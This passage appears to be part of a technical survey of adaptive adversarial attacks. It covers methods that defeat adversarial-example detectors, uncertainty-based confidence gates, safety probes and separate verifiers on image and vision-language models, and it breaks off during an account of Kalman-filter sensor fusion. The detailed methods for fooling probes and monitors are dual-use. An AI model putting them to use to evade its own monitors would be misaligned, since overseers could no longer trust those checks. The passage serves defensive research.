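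Verma and Swami's defence failed this last kind of check. They reported nearly 40% accuracy under a budget of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same mid-grey, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right across the ten classes. Verma and Swami had read the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

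Other attacks stop too early. Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks to differ from one another and reported 48% accuracy under ten-step attacks with a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. They then switched to a method that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

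### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

With a detector in place, the altered image has to get a wrong label and also pass as ordinary. The usual approach combines the two aims in one weighted sum:

J(x′) = L(x′, y) − λ · g(x′)

*L* is the classifier's loss, and *g* is the detector's score, which is positive for images the detector flags and negative for images it accepts. The weight λ sets how much the detector's score counts.

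Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why an attack that maximises this sum can stall. The sum can keep rising because the attack fools the detector more and more thoroughly, while the classifier still gives the right label. They call this perturbation waste, since the attack uses part of its budget on an aim it has already achieved.

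Suppose *L* is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that it is positive when the label is wrong. Three possible alterations of one photograph might have these invented values:

| Alteration | *L* | *g* | Outcome | *J*, λ = 0.1 | *J*, λ = 1 | *J*, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −6 | Right label, accepted | −0.4 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 1 | −1 | Wrong label, accepted | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
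| C | 4 | 1 | Wrong label, flagged | 3.9 | 3 | 2 |

Only B defeats the defence, but no λ gives it the highest total, because B has a higher total than A only if λ is below 0.4 and a higher total than C only if λ is above 1.5. Even when a suitable λ exists for the end of the search, the start may need a different one.

Carlini and Wagner had earlier avoided the weighted sum for one detector by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. They gave that class the score (*D* + 1) × *Z*, where *D* is the detector's output and *Z* is the highest score among the ordinary classes. If *Z* is 10 and the detector flags the image with *D* = 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and the system labels the image adversarial. If *D* is −0.5, the extra class scores 5 and the system gives an ordinary label. Any ordinary attack that makes the combined system give a chosen ordinary label therefore fools both the classifier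 and the detector, and theirs succeeded every time. They chose this formula partly because it keeps the new score on a similar scale to the others. When a loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single weight between the loss and the size of the perturbation works throughout.

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the sum altogether. In their selective attack, each step follows the classifier's gradient if the label is still right, and the detector's gradient otherwise. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, though, so each step can undo the one before. Their orthogonal attack removes the conflict. If *a* is the gradient the attack wants to follow and *b* is the other one, it steps along

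a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

With only two pixels, let *a* = (2, 1) and *b* = (−1, 0). Following *a* would move the first pixel the wrong way for the other aim. The formula gives (0, 1), which changes only the second pixel. A small step in this direction still makes progress along *a* without affecting the other aim.

They tried the orthogonal attack on four published detectors and the selective attack on three of them, with each detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The perturbation budget was 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255.

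| Detector | Success reported before | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that lure attacks) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (the network's internal activity) | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (disagreement with a second network) | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

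At the more usual budget of 0.031, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, it did less than half as well as the selective attack, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying it blindly to new defences. Designers can also use joint attacks to strengthen a defence. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a form of adversarial training for the detector itself, using images from attacks on both parts.

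### Matching the features of a natural image

An attacker can also avoid weighing one part against the other by imitating an ordinary image. The attacker picks a natural image *x*\* from a different class and looks for a small change to *x* that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x\*)‖²

where Φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that some layer of the network computes for *x*. If the two lists matched exactly, everything computed from them afterwards would match too, including the label and any detector's statistics.

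Tramèr and colleagues arrived at feature matching while attacking the generative classifier. They first tried to minimise the detector's measure directly, which was slow and didn't work. On CIFAR-10, the defence takes another network's features as input, and matching those features got past the classifier and detector every time. Features are harder to match in adversarially trained networks, so the method may work less well against a defence built on one.

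### The Odds are Odd

Roth and colleagues' detector, The Odds are Odd, rests on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones. It uses the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. Let *z*ᵧ be the logit of the class the network picks and *z*ᵢ that of another class. The detector measures how much of the winner's lead disappears when it adds noise δ to the image:

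[zᵧ(x) − zᵢ(x)] − E[zᵧ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ)]

It rejects the image if this drop exceeds a threshold for any class *i*. A natural photograph might have a lead of 10 that falls to 9 under noise, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 40, and noise might bring that down to 15, a drop of 25. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop as soon as the wrong class is barely ahead. Noise might turn their lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 8, a drop of 8.5. Both drops are much larger than the natural photograph's.

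The designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but the attack still produced abnormally large leads.

Tramèr and colleagues needed the wrong class to lead by an ordinary margin, so they matched the logits of a natural photograph from another class. The network gave the wrong label every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because when a detector runs more tests, each one must be more lenient to keep the false-alarm rate the same. The designers had used EOT to handle the randomness, but with the wrong objective. When Tramèr and colleagues applied it to the logit-matching loss, detection fell to 0%.

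### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

Hu and colleagues tried to detect adversarial images with two checks. The noise check rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much. The distance check runs an attack on the image and rejects it if the label takes too many steps to change. Natural images tend to pass both checks, because noise changes the output little and an attack changes the label in a few steps. An adversarial image with a very confident wrong label passes the noise check but fails the distance check, while one that is only just misclassified passes the distance check but fails the noise check.

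The designers' adaptive attack added up one loss for getting the wrong label, one for the noise check, and two for the distance check. Only the loss for the wrong label had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this loss dominated the other three.

They also noticed that, at a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard classifier loss and 32% with another, where they would have expected a difference of a few points. The gap arose because the designers' PGD code left out the sign function, which made the size of each step depend on the size of the gradient. With the less successful loss, that gradient can shrink to a hundred-thousandth or less when the network is confident, and the attack barely moves. The distance check counted its steps with the same code, so it was also a poor measure of distance.

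Tramèr and colleagues gave up on a combined loss. They used ordinary PGD to make a confidently misclassified image *x′*, and then looked along the straight line between it and the original:

x_α = α x′ + (1 − α) x

Both ends are within the budget, so every point between them is too. Near *x′* the image tends to fail the distance check, and near the boundary where the label changes it tends to fail the noise check. Often a stretch in between passes both. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced points was slow and sometimes missed this stretch, because the right α could be below 0.0001. The attack therefore halved the interval repeatedly, moving towards the boundary when only the distance check failed and away from it when only the noise check failed. Fourteen halvings are enough to shrink the interval containing α to less than 0.0001. If both checks failed, the attack restarted from a new *x′*.

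Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The detector caught none of the attacks on either dataset.

### Dummy classes

A standard attack can also fail because a defence has changed what counts as success. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave every class a partner called a dummy class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. They trained the network to put ordinary panda pictures mainly in "panda" and adversarially altered ones in "dummy panda". When the network is in use, a final step converts "dummy panda" to "panda", so an altered panda picture classified as "dummy panda" still gets the right label.

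They considered attackers who would try to bypass the dummy classes, and tested PGD aimed at randomly chosen classes, which was less effective than untargeted PGD. But they assumed that the attacker does not know which dummy class belongs to which real one, reasoning that the conversion step is not part of the network. They also say that an attacker could infer the pairs by querying the system, so by Kerckhoffs' principle the defence should not rely on keeping the pairing secret.

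Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed what happens when the attacker does know. With *K* real classes, *y* the right one and *y* + *K* its dummy, an ordinary attack tries to achieve

zᵧ − max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) < 0

The easiest way to do that is to raise the dummy class, which the defence then converts back to the right label. To defeat the defence, the attacker actually needs

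max(zᵧ, zᵧ₊ₖ) − max(zᵢ for i other than y and y + K) < 0

If the logits are 6 for panda, 7 for dummy panda and 5 for gibbon, the ordinary measure is 6 − 7 = −1, which would indicate a successful attack. The correct measure is 7 − 5 = 2, which reflects that the system still answers "panda".

Yu and colleagues raise two losses at once, one for the real class and one for its dummy:

L = w · CE(z, y) + (1 − w) · CE(z, y + K), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(zᵧ − zᵧ₊ₖ)))

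CE is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, which grows as the probability of the given class falls. The weight *w* places more emphasis on whichever of the two classes is more probable. In the panda example, setting *c* = 2, close to the value that worked best, gives 12% of the weight to panda and 88% to dummy panda.

They tested three adversarial training methods with dummy classes added, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The baseline for comparison is AutoAttack, a widely used package of four standard attacks. The figures without dummy classes come from Wang and colleagues.

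| Training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |

AutoAttack took 4,900 steps and DAWA at most 1,000. Against PGD adversarial training with dummy classes, DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. All three networks are less robust with dummy classes than without them. Dummy classes still improve accuracy on unaltered images, from 82.9% to 88.8% for PGD adversarial training.

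## Attacks on the uncertainty estimator

Many defences use a model's confidence as well as its answers. Confidence gates reject or defer low-confidence answers, and some detectors treat high uncertainty as a sign of tampering. A fusion step can use uncertainty to decide how much weight to give each sensor, and a safeguard stack may include a probe, a small classifier that classifies a larger model's internal activity. All these uses assume that a model is less confident when it is wrong. An attacker who can make that assumption false can defeat the defence without changing the model's answers.

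### False confidence and false doubt

Designers first used uncertainty to catch adversarial examples, reasoning that an altered image would leave the network less sure of its label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an early detector. Using Monte Carlo dropout, it runs the network many times, randomly switching off about half of its internal units each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. A later attack that also lowered the variance got past it 98% of the time, but needed a notably large perturbation.

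The perturbation had to be large because the attack also had to change the label. As an image moves from the right class towards a wrong one, the variance rises until the label flips, and falls only once the network clearly favours the wrong class. An attacker who doesn't need to change the label can avoid this rise. Ledda and colleagues propose a "stabilizing attack" that pushes the image towards whichever class the network already prefers.

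An attack on the uncertainty estimator can push its score in either direction. An over-confidence attack lowers the uncertainty score, so the system accepts answers it should have flagged, which harms its integrity. An under-confidence attack raises the score, so people ignore sound answers or waste time checking them, which harms availability. If police use a tool that counts people in video of a crowd, an over-confidence attack could lead them to trust an undercount made in bad light. In a hospital, an under-confidence attack on a tool that reads tumour scans would give doctors unnecessary work.

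If *U* is the uncertainty score and *f*(*x*) the label, an attacker who wants to move the score and keep the label has to solve

minimise γ · U(x′), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) = f(x)

Setting γ to 1 produces false confidence, and setting it to −1 produces false doubt. Ledda and colleagues leave out the condition on the label because their attacker does not care whether the label changes. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to include the condition, since accuracy then looks normal.

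Even when the label stays fixed, the class probabilities can vary widely. With ten classes, "cat" remains the label as long as it has the highest probability, which can be anything from just over 10% to 100%. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten are equally likely.

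In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier loss for creating false doubt only narrowed the gap between the two most likely classes. If those two end up at 50% each, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, which is less than a third of the maximum. They replaced it with a loss that pushes towards making all the probabilities equal.

The attacks targeted graph neural networks, which classify items, such as accounts in a payment network, partly by their connections. In one example, a fraudster connects to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts. The network still labels the fraudster's account fraudulent, but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%. Lowering the network's confidence can therefore also let an attacker through if the system acts automatically only when confidence is high.

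ACE, an attack on image classifiers that Galil and El-Yaniv introduced in 2021, lowers the classifier's confidence on every correctly classified image and raises it on every misclassified one, without changing any predicted label. A gate that filters predictions by confidence then tends to reject correct labels and accept wrong ones. The attacker needs the correct labels to know whether to raise or lower the confidence on each image.

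### How far an attacker can move the score

A network that resists one of these attacks may not resist another. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that covers attacks that lower entropy as well as attacks that raise it, in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). For each image, they look for the lowest and highest entropy that any permitted change can produce, and call the difference the uncertainty span. If an attacker can lower an image's entropy to 0.2 or raise it to 1.1, the image's span is 0.9.

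They used the span to test whether adversarial training protects a network's uncertainty as well as its labels. Their theory covers the case of two classes, A and B. Suppose that an image belongs to class A with probability *z*, that the network gives class A a probability of α, and that an attacker can lower the probability of the right class by β. The average training loss is then

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

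Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the best output is 0.82, whereas ordinary training would aim for 0.9. Adversarial training makes a network less confident, and Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker must therefore raise its confidence by more to create false confidence. False doubt should also be harder to create, because with two classes the entropy is highest at the boundary where the label flips, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach. The argument explains a tendency but does not bound the span.

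They measured 23 adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one network on which they considered gradient attacks unreliable. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. The maximum entropy there is 6.91 because ImageNet has a thousand classes.

They also mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten classes the networks had never seen, and altered the unfamiliar ones to lower the networks' predictive entropy. On unaltered images, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the six networks tested. Under attack, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth network's robust accuracy was 63.9%, only a little below the others' 66% to 71%.

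The results only partly support Ledda and colleagues' conclusion that designers can rely on existing adversarially trained networks and do not need a separate defence for uncertainty. Most of the networks kept some ability to recognise unfamiliar images, whereas the group had earlier found that even a small budget could make an undefended network more certain about such images than about any familiar one. But the sixth network shows that resisting wrong labels does not ensure resistance to false confidence.

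To be useful under attack, a score must have a span that is small compared with the gap between its values for right and wrong answers. A small span alone is not enough. A network that gave every image an entropy of 2 would have a span of zero, but its entropy could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Bayesian models and stated confidence

Unlike an ordinary network, which has one fixed set of weights, a Bayesian model averages over many plausible sets. Its uncertainty therefore also reflects how poorly the training data determines the weights. Some researchers had suggested that this makes Bayesian models naturally resistant to attack. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked the uncertainty directly, using gradients estimated from samples of the model's predictions.

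In their simplest case, linear regression, the variance of the prediction for an input *x* is

xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x + σ²

where σ² is the noise in the data and Λ grows as the data pins the weights down. An attacker who changes *x* can affect only the first term, which is tiny when there is plenty of data. Arce and colleagues therefore tried to create false doubt in a model trained on very little data. The attack mostly moved inputs away from the training examples, where the first term is larger.

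Small perturbations can also make a classifier's uncertainty estimates unreliable. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and tested it on both digits and letters. Without an attack, the entropy of its predictions was low for digits and high for letters. Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5 nearly erased this difference. When they kept only the images with the lowest entropy, as a confidence gate would, accuracy was much lower under attack than without it, whatever share of the images they kept.

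They found it easier to raise the entropy of the digits than to lower that of the letters. Dang and colleagues, using the standard losses on graph networks, found it easier to create false confidence than false doubt. The easier direction therefore depends on the model and the loss.

People who use a language model often cannot see its internal probabilities, so they ask it to state its confidence, for example as "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered this stated confidence by rewording or adding to the questions, instructions or worked examples in the prompt. They needed only the model's replies, and cut average confidence by up to 30% on models including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse. However, the attacks often changed the answers too, in some cases every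 answer that had been correct, so the experiments do not show how far an attacker can move stated confidence without changing the answer.

### Vision-language models with fixed answers

ACE had shown that an attacker can change an image classifier's confidence without changing its prediction, for several ways of estimating confidence, including Monte Carlo dropout and groups of networks. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) took this as settled and turned to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They wanted to know which confidence signals survive when the attacker has to keep a whole written answer the same, and why.

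Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four open-weight models: InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3, in versions with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from GQA and VQAv2, two benchmarks with varied questions about pictures, and from POPE, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. For each model and benchmark, they chose 500 questions that the model had answered correctly and 500 that it had got wrong.

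The attacks targeted seven readouts, which are ways of getting a confidence score from the model. One is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Two are probes that read the model's internal state at the end of the question or at the end of the answer. Two more measure how stable the answer is when something disturbs that internal state. The last two are possible defences: a readout that combines the individual ones, and a probe tied to the internal directions that decide the answer.

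The attack ran PGD on the image with a budget of 8/255, once to lower the score and once to raise it. It kept only versions of the image that left each token of the original answer clearly more likely than any alternative. The model then answered the question again, and the new answer had to match the original byte for byte. Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded the 41 of 12,000 questions that failed this check. The altered images differ from the originals about as much as a slightly cropped copy would, and in a minority of them the change is visible on close inspection.

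They measured whether confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones. Their strongest attacker knows which answers are right, and lowers confidence in those while raising it in the rest, as in ACE. Suppose the attacker can lower a right answer's confidence from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise a wrong answer's from 0.4 to 0.7. The wrong answer then ranks higher. If this happens to every pair of right and wrong answers, the AUROC is zero.

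The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, benchmark and readout. The table gives the median AUROC as a range across the three benchmarks. The last column covers only the two ordinary probes.

| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
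| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

A real attacker rarely knows which answers are right, but can use the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. In the 24 tests of this weaker attack, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. It can fall below chance because reversing the ranking of a score with an AUROC of 0.80 gives an AUROC of 0.20. A more informative score is therefore more useful to the attacker. Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited this test to two readouts because only those had separate data for deciding which scores counted as high.

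The attacker needs the model's weights and control over the image. Perturbations computed on Gemma or LLaVA lowered the AUROC of the answer's probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the same model, but by at most 0.05 on any other model. No single perturbation worked on all images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that compare the meanings of several sampled answers.

### Why the ranking collapses

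Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the AUROC into two parts. With 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, it is a share of *N* = 250,000 right–wrong pairs. Suppose that the two answers are identical in *M* of them, for example when the model correctly answers "yes" to one question and wrongly answers "yes" to another. Let *S*_same be the number of these pairs that the score ranks correctly, counting a tie as half, and let *S*_cross be the number for the other pairs. Then

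A = (S_same + S_cross) / N = (M/N) · (S_same/M) + ((N − M)/N) · (S_cross/(N − M))

Writing *w* for *M*/*N*, the share of pairs with identical answers, this becomes

A = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_cross

where *A*_same and *A*_cross are the AUROCs within each group of pairs. The attack cannot change *w*, because it leaves every answer as it was.

The one combination that stayed above 0.5 was Molmo on POPE, read by the probe tied to the answer. In this case *w* is 0.525, *A*_same is 0.567 and *A*_cross is 0.467, so

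A = 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.298 + 0.222 = 0.520

Identical answers make up just over half the pairs because nearly all answers are "yes" or "no". The attack can reverse the order of such a pair only if the ranges of scores it can reach for the two answers overlap. For example, a right "yes" that the attacker can move between 0.6 and 0.9 always stays above a wrong "yes" that can move between 0.2 and 0.5. The ranges overlapped in only 36% of the identical-answer pairs for Molmo, against 99.8% for the same kind of probe on InternVL. InternVL's *w* was almost the same, at 0.498, but its *A*_same and its total were both 0.002.

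Little overlap is not enough if identical answers are rare. With the same readout on GQA, only 6.6% of Molmo's pairs had identical answers. The ranges overlapped in 44% of those pairs, and the AUROC fell to 0.291.

The formula is true of any set of scores, attacked or not, so it shows where the ranking failed but cannot predict which readouts will fail. Under attack, six of the seven readouts for Molmo on POPE fell to an AUROC of 0.000. The result for the seventh is weak, because its 95% interval of 0.483 to 0.557 includes chance and its AUROC was only 0.671 even without an attack.

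When every answer is long and different, *w* is zero and only the second term remains. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with long answers, typically 77 to 97 tokens (words or word fragments) on three of the models and about 25 on Molmo. Only about 3% of the attack's steps left such an answer unchanged. The AUROC of the two ordinary probes still fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma and Molmo, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. None of the explanations they checked, including model size and answer length, accounted for the difference. The probability of the answer did worse than chance on all four models.

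The model's output probabilities can also change when its answer does not. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 90% and now gives it 60% still answers "yes". Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on the two ordinary probes with a limit on how far the probabilities of all possible next words could move. They measured this by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under a limit of 0.2, the attack on the probe at the end of the answer kept 62% of its effect on average, and the AUROC was still below 0.5 for every model and benchmark. Under a limit of 0.05, the attack kept 36% of its effect, and the AUROC was below 0.5 in only four of the twelve cases.

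Gemma is the clearest case. At the 0.2 limit, its sampled answers varied no more than they would without an attack, yet the attack kept 83% to 93% of its effect. Confidence thus depends partly on the finer details of the output, but an attacker can reverse it with hardly any visible change in the model's answers.

### What a confidence gate loses

To measure the damage to a working system, Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a gate that used the combined readout. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images and kept it fixed during the attack. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, the attacked gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. That attack changed images to move the probability of the answer, without targeting the gate. When they targeted the gate itself, the figure rose to 89.4%.

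Whether such a gate is worse than none depends on which answers it accepts more often. Suppose that the model is right with probability π, and that the gate accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Accepted answers are more accurate than the full set of answers if the gate accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and less accurate if it accepts them at a lower rate. For InternVL on POPE, the gate normally accepted right answers 2.9 times as often as wrong ones. Under the attack aimed at the answer's probability, it accepted them 0.22 times as often. In the test set, where half the answers are right, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

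InternVL normally gets 89.5% of POPE questions right. The gate raises the accuracy of accepted answers to 96.1% on unaltered images, but the attack lowers it to 65.4%, which is worse than accepting every answer. The attack aimed at the answer's probability made the gate worse than no gate for eight of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, and the attack aimed at the gate did so for all twelve.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Looser thresholds reduced the loss of accuracy, but mainly because the gate was hardly filtering any more. The attacks used the true labels to choose their direction, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker without the labels would achieve.

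### Training a more robust probe

An obvious remedy is to train the probe against the attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues added a weighted penalty to the training loss for the largest change that attacks caused in the probe's score without changing the answer. A larger weight puts more emphasis on stability. The results for Gemma on POPE are typical of the trade-off.

| Weight of the penalty | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack |
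|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.865 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.385 |

A probe cannot change the internal state it reads, so it can become more stable only by ignoring the directions in which the attack moves that state. Those directions also carry much of the information about whether the answer is right.

Before training, Khanmohammadi and colleagues decided that a successful probe must keep an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and, without an attack, beat a score based only on the answer's wording. No probe met both criteria for any pair of model and benchmark. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, had an average AUROC of 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 under attack. For eleven of the twelve pairs, they trained against a weaker attack than they tested with, so training against a stronger one might do somewhat better.

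This is compatible with the more hopeful results of Ledda and colleagues, who studied networks in which adversarial training had changed all the weights. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only the probes and left the vision-language models unchanged. No one has yet tested whether adversarial training of a whole vision-language model would protect its confidence.

Another defence tested was to clean up the image with JPEG compression. When the compression was strong enough to be noticeable, the attacker could still reach 38% to 76% of the original range of scores for one of the probes, even though the attack was not designed to survive compression. The compression also changed between 3% and 36% of the model's answers.

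Randomised smoothing, which averages the score over noisy copies of the image, did much better against images altered to fool the unsmoothed probe. With LLaVA on GQA, the smoothed probe had an AUROC of 0.784 on these images. The AUROC fell to 0.200 when Khanmohammadi and colleagues used EOT to average over the noise during the attack. They ran this adaptive test on only two of the four models.

### A separate verifier

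A designer could instead pass the image, question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and ask whether the answer is right. The attacker then has to fool a model with different weights while keeping the first model's answer unchanged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested all twelve ordered pairs of their models and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier. The last column leaves out the three pairs with Molmo as the verifier, because their copy of Molmo's image processing was inexact and gave misleading gradients.

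| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC, all 12 pairs | AUROC, 9 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None; images altered to fool the first model | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees accept or reject | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees the score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Has the gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

When the attacker had no access to the verifier, the attack reduced the verifier's AUROC but left it above chance. On the same images, the first model's own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.05. An attacker who could see the verifier's score reduced the verifier's AUROC to about chance within 600 queries, and one with access to the verifier's gradients reduced it to below chance.

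The attacker appears to do worse when it can see the verifier's decisions than when it has no access at all. This is probably because the no-access test used the true labels to pick the most damaging of the available images. An attacker without the labels would have to guess which image to use.

Some of the verifier's judgements were hard to change because they started far from the threshold. With the strongest verifier, the answers that queries could not flip started an average of 0.335 from the threshold, compared with 0.047 for those they could flip. A verifier that is more certain of its correct judgements should therefore be harder to attack by queries. The verifiers in this test were only moderately good even without an attack, and two of the twelve pairs did no better than chance.

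A separate verifier helps until an attacker can query its score or copy its weights. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a designer should not count on these limits on the attacker for long, because a trained model is large and hard to replace once it leaks.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

All these tests show only what particular attacks achieved. A proof could rule out every attack within the budget. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a simple condition that would be enough. Suppose that no permitted change can move any answer's score by more than γ. If a right answer starts more than 2γ above a wrong one, the attacker cannot reverse their order, because the right answer can fall by at most γ and the wrong one can rise by at most γ. Writing *g* for the gap between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the AUROC under attack must satisfy

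A ≥ P(g > 2γ) + ½ P(g = 2γ)

For example, if the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and γ is 0.1, the attacker can at worst move them to 0.7 and 0.6, which keeps their order. With a γ of 0.2, the attacker can move them to 0.6 and 0.7 and reverse the order.

For each readout, they calculated the largest γ that would guarantee a better ranking than the answer's wording alone could give. A single answer that moves by more than γ disproves the guarantee. They found such an answer in every case except Gemma's answer probability on GQA, which ranked answers too poorly for any guarantee to be useful. Typically, about two-thirds of the answers that the attack could move exceeded the limit.

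These readouts fail this condition, so nobody can give them this kind of worst-case guarantee, but they will not necessarily collapse. The answer-tied probe for Molmo on POPE stayed slightly above chance even though 23% of its movable answers exceeded the limit.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that other proven guarantees about uncertainty cover different things. Certified-uncertainty methods limit how high a class's probability can go for any input close to a given one, or ensure that unfamiliar inputs remain distinguishable from familiar ones. These guarantees can prevent false confidence about an input unlike anything in the training data, but they don't ensure that right answers score higher than wrong ones on familiar inputs.

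Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, chosen so that the set includes the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Adversarially robust versions maintain this guarantee when an attacker changes the input within the budget, but they don't guarantee that the set will be small. An attacker can therefore enlarge the sets until they are useless to the user without breaking the guarantee, because a set of every possible answer always includes the right one.

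## Attacks on the fusion of several sensors

An uncertainty estimate can also determine how much weight a machine gives to each of its sensors. Self-driving cars and drones carry several kinds, such as cameras, radar, GPS receivers and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The fusion step combines their readings to estimate, for example, where the vehicle is or what is around it.

Engineers use fusion mainly because different conditions disturb different sensors. Reflected signals can mislead a GPS receiver, while rain and fog interfere with LiDAR. Many researchers have also treated fusion as a defence, reasoning that if an attacker falsifies one sensor, the correct readings from the others should outweigh it, so the attacker would have to falsify several at once. The sensors would then be in parallel, in the reliability engineer's sense, but this depends on how the fusion step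 combines their readings.

### How a Kalman filter weighs a reading

Localisation, working out the vehicle's own position, usually uses a Kalman filter to fuse sensor data. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) counted 18 papers on localisation by sensor fusion at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, of which 14 used one.

The filter stores an estimate *x* of the vehicle's state, which includes its position and speed, and a measure *P* of how uncertain that estimate is. It alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it moves the estimate forward using acceleration and rotation from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), and adds some uncertainty to *P*. In the update step, a reading *z* arrives from GPS or LiDAR with its own uncertainty *R*, and the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

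K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x + K(z − Hx)

P̂ = P − K H P

*H* converts the state into whatever the sensor measures, and *K*, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves. For a single position coordinate that the sensor measures directly, *H* is 1 and the equations reduce to

K = P / (P + R), x̂ = x + K(z − x), P̂ = (1 − K)P

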